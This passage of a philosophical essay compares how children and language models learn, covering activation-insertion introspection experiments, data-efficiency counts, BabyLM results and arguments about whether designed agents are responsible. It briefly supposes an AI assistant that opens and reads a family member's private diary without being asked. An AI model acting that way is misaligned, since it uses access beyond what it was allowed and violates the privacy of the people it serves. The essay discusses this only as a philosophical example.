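Their conclusion seems right, but it is less clear that selecting designs by their results on language tests produces a bias *for language*. A farmer who keeps the horses that win ploughing contests may end up with horses that are good at pulling anything. Similarly, a design may win language tests because it learns quickly from any long sequence. It may also win because its makers had more text and more computers, which are not biases of the design.

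The transformer, the design behind most current language models, also works well on images, which is one sign of a more general ability. Chemla and Nefdt reply that a large network may contain separate parts for separate tasks, so a single model isn't evidence of a single way of learning. But if those parts became separate during training, the network learned its specialisation rather than inheriting it from the selection of designs.

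Chemla and Nefdt also discuss experiments by Julie Kallini and colleagues, who trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as English with the words in each sentence shuffled or reversed. The models learned English more easily than the altered versions. Chemla and Nefdt find this unsurprising because people selected these models for human language. But Kallini and colleagues note that the models' design favours information from nearby words. That bias could also help a model learn tunes.

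In other respects the models' biases are not very human, so if selection has given them a bias for language, it is not the same as ours. Researchers have found strings of words that mean nothing to English speakers but get a model to name a country's capital more reliably than an English question does. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that a model trained on English also learns a much larger language that no person would learn.

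Researchers could test the doubtful step directly by taking some designs that people had selected for language and others selected for, say, predicting the weather, and training them all from scratch on the same modest amounts of text and weather records. If the first group learned language better than the second but weather no better, selection would have given them a bias for language. So far, Chemla and Nefdt have shown that a model's success is poor evidence *against* inborn biases in children, not that it is evidence for them.

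### Interfering with a running model

As a network processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Researchers can change these numbers directly or switch off parts of the network. Neither change arrives as text, so both resemble the girl's stroke, which reached her nerve cells without passing through her senses. Permanently removing part of a network is closer to the stroke. Changing the activations leaves the weights as they were, so it is more like stimulating a brain with an electrode.

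*Signs of introspection in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025) announced experiments on whether a model can notice that somebody has done this to it, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in detail. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread pattern to one layer while the model answered.

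A trial counted as a success if the model coherently said it had detected an inserted thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the insertion from its own answer. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one. The insertions also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

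The model usually failed to detect weak insertions, and strong ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage". After a strong insertion of "dust", for example, the model wrote that it saw a speck of dust, and at still higher strengths it often wrote nonsense. Random patterns were harder to detect than concepts. They had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

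In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models named the concept and repeated the sentence word for word far more often than chance, so the insertion had not simply replaced the text.

He also forced models to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually said it was an accident. But when he inserted the pattern for that word before the forced answer, they were more likely to say they had meant it, and some made up a reason. Inserting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect.

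### What does the model notice?

Later experiments suggest that models can detect an insertion without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) inserted 821 concepts into two large models with public weights, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple."

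If the insertion stopped before Qwen started to answer, Qwen still detected about as many insertions but usually mentioned the right word less often. This suggests that the model often names "bread" because the pattern is still making it more likely to talk about bread as it answers. At one setting where detection looked most convincing, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because the model reported inserted thoughts more often than that.

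This effect may not occur in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested a small version of Llama and found that an insertion also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This general bias towards "yes" was enough to explain all its apparent detections.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models can distinguish text from other interference. The researchers added trials in which nothing was inserted, but the user told the model in the text that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect insertions often reported an inserted thought in these trials. When the researchers also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may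 have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models have no access to their own states.

Removing some of a model's activity can even improve detection. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removed the pattern of activity that goes with refusing requests from the model Gemma. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that later training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. If so, the removal was more like the operation to repair a patient's kidneys than like the girl's stroke.

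Inserting a concept resembles the Latin pill in two respects. The change in what the model says depends on the concept, so inserting "ocean" instead of "bread" tends to make it talk about the sea. The insertion also gives the model no evidence about oceans or bread. A random pattern or a missing part is more like the stroke, because nobody chose any content for it.

Text also stays in the context, where the model can reread it and check it against other text. An inserted pattern, like the stroke, contains no claim to check, and it changes the processing the model would use to check one. Anyone who can see both the text and the activations can tell the difference, even if the model can't report it. A newborn girl can't tell that she has had a stroke either, but it is still an injury rather than something she learned.

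### Running one cause at a time

Researchers can sometimes find out which part of a model's training was responsible for a surprising behavior. We usually can't do this with a child, because we can't repeat her history with one part left out. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training that enables a model to detect insertions, using OLMo, whose developers had published its weights after each stage. The ability was absent after pretraining and after training on sample answers. It appeared only after preference training, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse.

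They then went back to the weights from before preference training and gave copies of them different further training.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs of answers, favouring the better one | +14.4 points |
| Pairs of answers, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| The better answers alone | −13.5 points |
| Pairs of answers, favouring the worse one | −21.8 points |

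All the copies had the same design, starting weights and pretraining, so none of these could explain the differences. Newport and colleagues, however, could compare stroke survivors only with their siblings, whose genes and childhoods were different. The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, because the better answers alone were not enough.

Researchers can also vary chance separately by training the same design on the same text with a new random seed. The differences between the resulting models are a kind of developmental noise, but the experimenter can control it. The control isn't perfect, because large computers can introduce tiny rounding differences even when the seed is the same.

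With enough computers, one could train every design on every collection of text, several times each, and fill in the kind of table that Lewontin wanted for genes and surroundings. This is practical only for fairly small models or for the later stages of training, because pretraining a large model is very expensive. A full table would show what would have happened if the makers had changed the design or the text, whereas we can't raise the girl again without the clot to see how she would have turned out. For Lewontin's reasons, even a full table would not give each cause a fixed share of the result.

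## Do people learn from less input than machines once inheritance is counted?

A ten-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. Developers may train a large language model on more than a hundred thousand times as much text, so people often conclude that humans learn from far less input than machines do. Following Altman's sum, we would add what evolution gave the child, but it isn't obvious how to turn an inheritance into an amount.

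### Words and tokens

Frank (2023) gives a generous upper limit of about a million words heard a month, or 60 million by the age of five and about 200 million by twenty. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, assume 30,000 words a day, which comes to 100 million in about nine years.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many companies keep their totals secret, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed in 2025 that it had trained its open model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. In round numbers,

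15 trillion tokens ÷ 100 million words = 150,000.

At 30,000 words a day, a child would need about 1.4 million years to hear that much. The ratio slightly overstates the model's input, because a token averages only about three quarters of an English word. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 112,500.

### Four ways to count

To include input other than words, we need a common unit, usually the byte. One byte is eight bits, enough to store a letter. An English word takes about six bytes with the space after it, so the child's 100 million words come to 0.6 gigabytes. A token takes about four bytes, so the model's 15 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes, 100,000 times as much.

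The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits into about 0.8 gigabytes. A child has two copies, but they are nearly the same. This figure is an upper limit on what she inherits for learning, because much of the genome is repetitive and only part of it affects the brain. Adding it raises her total from 0.6 to 1.4 gigabytes, which narrows the gap only about twofold. The model still gets about 44,000 times as much. The model also has an inheritance, in its design and training code, but that adds a negligible few megabytes to its 60 terabytes.

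Adding vision changes the result completely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a small child has already taken in as much data as the largest language models. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts the amount that reaches a four-year-old through vision at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records another version of his calculation:

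16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

The child gets nearly twice as much data as our model on the smaller figure and about 19 times as much on the larger one. But some estimates of what the optic nerves carry are far lower, at 1 to 10 million bits a second. Over the same waking hours, that adds up to between 7 and 72 terabytes, so the child might get anywhere from an eighth as much data as the model to slightly more than the model.

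We could also try to count the trials of natural selection. According to the online essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, each organism's lifetime was like one attempt in a much longer search, whose goal was successful reproduction. It is hard to say how many bytes one attempt is worth. If each of the hundred billion people in Altman's sum had heard 100 million words and we counted every word, the total would be a million times the model's text. But natural selection depends on how many children people leave, not on what they hear, and two bits would be enough to record whether a person left none, one, two or more. That gives 25 gigabytes for all hundred billion people, far less than the model's text. Both totals leave out every ancestor who was not human.

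There is no agreed way to choose between these units. Whichever one we chose, we would have to apply it to the machine as well, since developers may have tried millions of models, as Chemla and Nefdt point out.

| What we count | Person | Model | Result | Assumptions and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.6 gigabytes | 60 terabytes | The model gets 100,000 times as much | 100 million words of 6 bytes, in line with Frank and Ziv and colleagues; 15 trillion tokens of 4 bytes, close to Moonshot AI's figure |
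| Language and genome | At most 1.4 gigabytes | 60 terabytes | The model gets at least 44,000 times as much | 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each |
| Language, genome and vision | About 100 terabytes, or over 1,000 | 60 terabytes | The person gets about 2 or 19 times as much | LeCun's estimates for a four-year-old, from The Next Web and Le; lower estimates for the optic nerves can put the model ahead |
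| All of these and the trials of natural selection | No agreed figure | No agreed figure | None | *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* counts a lifetime as one attempt, but nobody knows how many bytes that is |

### What a byte can do

The table counts all bytes equally, although some are more useful to a learner than others. Half a second of a teacher saying "ship" takes up about 44,000 bytes as a CD-quality recording, while the written word takes up four. The recording also captures her accent and mood, but the four bytes are more useful to a child learning to spell the word.

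LeCun's calculation multiplies waking hours by nerve fibres, so it gives the same total for a child who spends four years watching carpenters and cooks as for one who spends them looking at a blank wall. He accepts that video is highly redundant, meaning that much of it can be predicted from the rest, but he thinks this is an advantage. A learner can practise by guessing a hidden part of a scene from the visible parts, which would be impossible if the parts were unrelated. This is a good reason to think that children learn a lot from looking, but it also means that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much they learn.

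Some evidence suggests that seeing helps with learning words. Scientific American reported on a simple model that learned to match words to images from just 61 hours of everyday footage and sound, though matching "ball" to a picture of a ball is much simpler than learning grammar. One reader of the essay on sample efficiency also pointed out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are generally about as capable as anyone else except where sight or hearing is directly needed. The reader estimated that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, so if the amount of data explained why people learn so well, people born blind should be far behind.

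The three events in the girl's life show that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much an input affects learning. Her gene variant might differ from the ordinary version by one letter, or two bits, yet could affect everything she reads. The sentence that taught her about s and h took 288 bits. Her stroke isn't in the table because a clot adds no data, but it may have changed how much she learned from every later word.

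### How a small genome can matter

Suppose a safe has a code of 40 binary digits. There are about a trillion possible codes, so a burglar who tried them one by one would need half a trillion attempts on average. The owner can spare her daughter that search by giving her the code on a slip of paper. The code takes up only five bytes, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much work they save her.

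A genome could be like the slip of paper. Natural selection tested a vast number of variants over hundreds of millions of years, and the genome records some of what worked. Maynard Smith and Shea describe this kind of inherited information. So the second row of the table shows only that the result of the search is short, not that inheritance matters little to learning.

The genome is too small to describe every connection in the brain. Even one bit for each of perhaps 150 trillion connections would take about 19 terabytes, some 24,000 times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. He argued that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains, and that genomes must contain rules for growing these brains. A knitting pattern similarly gives a rule, such as repeating two stitches to the end of every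 row, instead of listing every stitch.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts from this that animals whose genomes can specify less of the brain should depend more on learning after birth. But a comparison between species could fit the prediction for other reasons, such as differences in how long parents care for their young.

Researchers have imitated the bottleneck in artificial networks by using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains. The idea comes from the molecules on nerve cells that help guide which cells connect. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could compress several kinds of network by several orders of magnitude this way. Before any training of their own, the large networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. The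 compressed wiring also helped networks learn from new data on complex tasks, though not on simple ones.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), such a small network generated weights for a large one, and these weights kept a simple structure throughout. Weights learned directly were more complicated in the parts that had learned most recently. This supports the idea that a bottleneck favours simple wiring, which may be easier to adapt to new tasks. Whether simple wiring is useful depends on the tasks, since some may need more detail than it can provide.

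### Inheriting a way to learn

These experiments compress what a network has already learned, as if a mother could pass on her piano lessons in her genes. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried to avoid this. They treated a network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, they trained the networks briefly and selected those that then performed best. The next generation inherited its parents' weights from before this training, with some random changes, so the procedure selected networks for how well they could learn.

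On one task, the networks had to learn which features belong to which things, such as animals and plants. A network without inherited weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the examples to reach the required standard, while one with 4,000 generations behind it needed only 148. The inherited weights did not make the networks better at the task before training. On another task, balancing a pole, networks with 2,000 generations behind them initially kept the pole up for about five steps, no better than untrained networks without inherited weights. So a learner can inherit a faster way of learning without inheriting any useful knowledge that shows in its behaviour before training.

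The journal eLife published two critical reviews alongside *Evolution imposes an inductive bias*. One reviewer objected that the experiment is an implausible model of evolution because each generation passes on all its weights. A real genome couldn't hold that much, so the experiment leaves out the bottleneck. The same reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks alternate between brief training and random change, with no selection. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to selection. The other reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery of earlier ones, and suspected that the results depend heavily on settings such as the amount of training in each generation.

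The network that learned in 148 passes came at the end of 4,000 generations of training and selection on the same task. It needed less than a tenth as much practice as the others if we count only its own lifetime, but far more if we include the generations before it.

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, passed on much less. They trained a language model with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, and reduced each remaining weight to a fixed positive or negative value. They then retrained the thinned network and repeated the process over six generations, until a quarter of the connections were left. This wiring, which they call a connectome, was the starting point for a new model. They trained this model on a separate 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, to approximate the language a child hears by age ten.

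They compared it with two other models trained on the same 100 million tokens. One had the same number of connections, placed at random, and the other was an ordinary network with all of its connections. The model with inherited wiring was the best of the three at predicting text and on two standard tests of common sense and knowledge. The one with random wiring was clearly the worst. So it mattered which connections the model inherited, and having fewer of them was no advantage in itself.

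Two bits are enough to record whether each connection is missing, positive or negative, so the whole connectome fits into 31 megabytes. The text that the new model read takes up about 400 megabytes. A small inheritance therefore gave the next learner the benefit of a large amount of earlier work. But Kotar and Tuckute say that they do not claim to imitate evolution exactly, and the inheritance in their experiment is more specific than a child's could be. Web pages shaped the wiring, and the new model then learned from more web pages, whereas no child's ancestors were selected for predicting English text.

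### Giving a model a child's share of words

The 15 trillion tokens a model gets may be far more than it needs to learn what a child learns. They include law, chemistry, computer programs and dozens of languages, and few ten-year-olds know much about any of these. It would be fairer to train a model on as many words as a child hears and test how well it learns the language.

Researchers have held a yearly contest of this kind, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. Contestants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the fourth contest would add Dutch and Chinese to English. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar, such as "The girls read" and "The girls reads". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher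 probability, so guessing would score 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winners of the first three contests and some related models. The best score on BLiMP was 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled answers of 20 people score 96%. On this test, a model trained on roughly as many words as a child gets scores close to an individual person. The ratio of 150,000 to 1 is therefore a very misleading estimate of how much more text a machine needs to learn ordinary grammar.

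Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn knowledge. One model scored 65% on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. Models hardly did better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when, according to some studies, they process grammar much as adults do.

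Models that score well on BLiMP also get some help that children don't. Since the third contest, contestants have been allowed to train a model on the same text up to ten times, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion in total. The organisers defended repeated passes by saying that people can keep learning from their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers didn't justify this comparison. Contestants can also use as much computing as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The highest-scoring models learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas someone listening to speech has to wait for the next word.

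Little of the training text resembles what children hear. Only about 10% of the text used to train the models with the two best BLiMP scores was speech addressed to children, and the rest included educational web pages and text written by other models. But replacing such text with conversations between parents and children doesn't reliably help. Models trained on 4.3 million words of these conversations got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues think children and language models may learn in different ways, perhaps because a child pays attention to who is talking. The scores may also match because BLiMP mostly tests constructions that are common in any kind of English.

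### What the gap shows about inborn biases

Linguists disagree about what to conclude from this. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) say in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that the central mystery of language learning is how young children become fluent after hearing so little, and that language models show little promise of solving it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the models' need for so much data as evidence that they lack human inductive biases.

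The dispute continued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued that language models can teach linguists something about language. In a commentary, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis and colleagues called the models useless for linguistics. They argued that the models need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, while human language depends on a system in the mind that builds hierarchically structured thoughts.

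Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system can learn hierarchical structure from strings of words. Children hear only a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that children lack inborn biases. They think the models count against the narrower view that these biases must be strict rules specific to language. A learner might instead have many mild preferences. Some of these, such as a preference for linking things that are close together, might also help with tasks other than language.

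Large models support this view for a learner with trillions of words, but a child encounters far fewer. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers should study learning from less data, and say it would be informative if models could never learn certain structures from about as many words as a person encounters. They also cite an experiment in which changing the training goal led a network to form questions using sentence structure, although earlier networks trained on the same examples had used word order. Bazin and colleagues note that the training text in that experiment was not the kind that children hear. They conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the argument for inborn knowledge of grammar nor prove that such knowledge is necessary.

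Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro defend inborn grammar differently in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*. They argue that training a language model is a kind of evolution, so it can't show what a child could learn without innate knowledge. But they define evolution as blind variation and selection in a population over generations. Training usually changes a single network rather than a population, and the changes aren't blind, because each is calculated to reduce the network's errors. Their conclusion is still partly right, though for a simpler reason, since a model's success with trillions of words is little evidence of what a child could learn from 100 million.

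The gap in data doesn't show that children have inborn knowledge of grammar, because other things could help them learn from few words, such as what they already know about the world. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in which people played an unfamiliar video game. Players normally finished in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that they couldn't be recognized. People clearly bring a lot of knowledge to a new game, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it they inherited and how much they learned as children.

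A bias that helps with language may also come from something other than language. The same essay describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who first trained a network on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, in which the squares of a grid changed according to hidden rules. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as much web text. The patterns contained no words or grammar, so the network probably gained a general ability to work out a rule from examples.

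The essay's author also suggests that people need less data because their brains are so large. Larger networks do learn more from the same text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues summarised this in a formula for a model's prediction error L, given its number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where the other letters are constants. If developers spend their computing power as efficiently as possible, the last two terms are about equal. A network with infinitely many weights would have no A/N^α term, so its B/D^β term could double without increasing the total error. Since β is about 0.3, D could then fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. A reader of the essay cited this argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who concludes that size alone can't explain a gap of thousands or millions. The formula describes one family of networks, and a brain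 might follow another with different constants. But that would mean the brain has a better design or a better way of learning, and not just more connections.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that earlier training can also give a network new biases. A network trained on many small learning problems can then learn a new artificial language from a few examples. A child's ancestors faced many learning problems too, so evolution could have given her a similar advantage. In both cases, the bias could be specific to language but need not be.

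### What stays true on every count

Children hear far fewer words than large language models read, even though the genome and everything they see add to their total input. Whether people learn from less input overall depends on what we count. They do if we count only language and genes, but they may not if we include what they see, and there is no definite answer if we include natural selection.

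We can also compare what children and models learn from a similar number of words, without deciding how many bytes to count for genes or for what a child sees. So far, children do better on some kinds of grammar, such as forming complicated questions. Inheritance may well be part of the reason. But anyone who largely credits evolution is explaining how children learn from so few words, and so has to accept that they do.

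## Are machines less the source of their acts because others made them?

Suppose the girl, at ten, reads her brother's diary without asking. Her teacher taught her to read, but hardly anyone would blame the teacher. Now suppose the family's AI assistant, a language model that can open files on their computer, reads the diary although nobody told it to. Many people would blame the company that made it. They may have practical reasons, since a company can pay damages or fix the model. But some also think the girl was the source of what she did, while the model only carried out what others had put into it.

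### Lovelace's objection

This idea is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to do. People often repeat this as the claim that a machine can do only what we order, but Turing noted that her sentence doesn't contain the word "only".

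One of Turing's replies to Lovelace, in 1950, was that she had seen no evidence of a machine that originates things. Babbage's engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

Turing also said that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he described a short program of his that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier answers. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that programmers foresee everything their programs do, but it doesn't show that machines originate anything, since dice are also unpredictable and originate nothing. Turing expected his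 critic to say that the surprise reflected no credit on the machine.

Turing's best reply was to ask who could be certain that his own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If a machine's work isn't its own because it grew from something others supplied, then most people's work isn't their own either.

Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory in response to one. Although he did not claim this was a convincing argument, it suggests that a mind can originate something even when somebody else supplied the first idea.

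### What "put in" has to mean

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä call it the standard view that adult human beings are responsible for their actions and robots are not. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* gives a reason for the second half. Robots are products of engineering, it argues, so they can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires. We can put the popular form of this idea as an argument:

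1. Everything a machine does follows from what others put into it.
2. Not everything a person does follows from what others put into her.
3. An agent is the source of an act only if the act does not follow entirely from what others put in.
4. Therefore people can be the source of their acts, and machines can't.

The first two premises have to use "put in" in the same sense. Here are three senses it could have.

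| What "put in" means | Does everything a language model does follow from it? | Does everything a person does follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content that arrived through an input channel | No, because the design and starting weights also matter | No, because genes and injuries also matter |
| Any cause that began outside the agent | Yes, apart from chance | Yes, apart from chance |
| What somebody deliberately chose | No, because nobody chose the starting weights or most of what the model learned from its text | No, because nobody chose her gene variant or her stroke |

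None of them gives "yes" for the model and "no" for the girl. The argument seems to work only if we count every outside cause for the machine but just lessons for the person. Abel and colleagues also argue that whether something is the source of its act depends on which variables we include in the description.

A pocket calculator would get a "yes" in the last row, because its makers chose everything that matters to its answers. A defender could cite this case, but it doesn't extend to language models, whose makers chose much less, though still far more than any parent does.

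### Nobody makes their own starting point

The table also leaves out what the girl herself contributed. If she decided to practise reading every evening and this made her more patient, she seems to have made part of her own character.

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that this isn't enough. In outline, his argument is:

1. When we act for a reason, what we do depends on how we are mentally, including what we want and value.
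2. So to be truly responsible for what we do, we must be truly responsible for how we are, at least in some respects.
3. To be responsible for that, we must have chosen to be that way.
4. We could choose only in the light of wants and values that we already had, and we would have to be responsible for those too.
5. That would take an endless series of earlier choices, which nobody can complete.

He concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything. By "true" responsibility he means the kind people would need for it even to make sense that punishing them forever in hell could be just. He accepts that people can change themselves, but whether the girl tries to become more patient, and how far she succeeds, depends on what heredity and experience have already made her. Chance can't make her truly responsible either, because she would deserve no credit if a random event in her brain made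 her more patient.

Strawson's argument does not depend on where we draw the line between the girl and her input. She didn't choose her gene variant, whether we call it input or part of her initial state. The argument also applies to a language model. Even if a model helped write examples for its later training, what it wrote depended on its earlier training. So if the argument works, neither people nor machines are ultimately responsible.

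Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, objects to the requirement that we create ourselves in order to be morally responsible. He argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts it. For example, we may feel sorry for a bully when we learn how his father treated him, but still hold the bullying against him. The objection is fair because Strawson presents the requirement as obvious. Strawson could answer that we are blaming the bully in a weaker sense than the one he has in mind.

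Whoever is right, the requirement has to be the same for everyone. If the girl can be the source of an act without having made her own character, then not having made its own character can't disqualify a model.

### A designed person

Perhaps machines are disqualified because somebody else designed them, rather than because they didn't make themselves. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a person who was also designed. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a man who will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain act, say robbing a bank, is best, and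 does it.

Philosophers use such cases against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the usual form of the argument: Ernie is not responsible for what he does, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe is responsible.

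Derk Pereboom, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion through four cases in which Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him in advance to reason that way.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum got the same tendencies from ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

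Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. In the terms used for the girl, he moves the same influence from Plum's working brain to his initial state, then to his education, and finally to causes that nobody arranged. If Pereboom is right, Plum's responsibility doesn't depend on whether we call the influence input.

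Michael McKenna starts with the fourth case instead of the first. He says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should be just as undecided about the first. This seems a good reply, because the similarity between neighbouring cases gives us no reason to start at one end rather than the other.

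Determinism may not be what troubles us about these cases. De Marco and Cyr describe versions in which the manipulated person has a small chance of fainting before she decides. Her act is then no longer determined, but most people would still hesitate to blame her. Mickelson's explanation of Ernie's case is that Ernie had no part in creating himself. That is true of everyone, so this explanation leads back to Strawson's conclusion that free will is impossible.

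### Does it matter that somebody intended it?

Suppose a second Ernie grows from a zygote with exactly the same atoms, but nobody planned how they came together. He lives the same life, thinks the same thoughts and robs the same bank. If only the second Ernie is responsible, the difference must come from a plan the first has never heard of, even though it didn't change how he thought.

*Zygote Argument Remixed* imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie because they intend him to do a particular thing thirty years later. It concludes that their intentions are irrelevant to whether he is responsible. De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, a kind woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. She wakes up, considers killing her neighbour and does it. No one manipulated Natalie, so people who don't blame her must have some other reason for excusing her.

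Natural selection has no intentions, yet it could in principle produce the same agent as a designer. So if we judge only the agent, our verdict should be the same whichever produced it. But a designer's intention matters when we judge the designer. Diana is to blame for the robbery even if Ernie is too, and it would be odd for her to scold him for it. Similarly, a company can be to blame for what its AI assistant did, whether or not the assistant was the source of its act.

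A better argument that intention matters is that what Ernie does depends on Diana's wishes as well as his own. If she had wanted him to guard the bank, she would have made a different zygote. Perhaps an agent is less the source of an act the more closely the act follows somebody else's wishes. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, also denies that Ernie is relevantly like an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

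But this argument applies only weakly to language models. Diana knew about the robbery thirty years ahead, whereas the developers who chose the training text for the family's assistant and the feedback on its answers had never heard of the brother's diary. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. If the problem is control by somebody else's wishes, it comes in degrees, and a person with a strict enough upbringing could have it too. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility.

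### Where the values came from

One reply to Mele's case is to accept that Ernie is responsible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that how freely a person acts doesn't depend on where his motives came from. John Martin Fischer has suggested that we hesitate to call Ernie responsible because he lacks autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require.

This reply is harder to accept in another of Mele's cases. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about cruelty and set out to get rid of his doubts. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists secretly replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. The next day she plans and commits a murder. She and Chuck now have much the same values, but many people would blame only Chuck.

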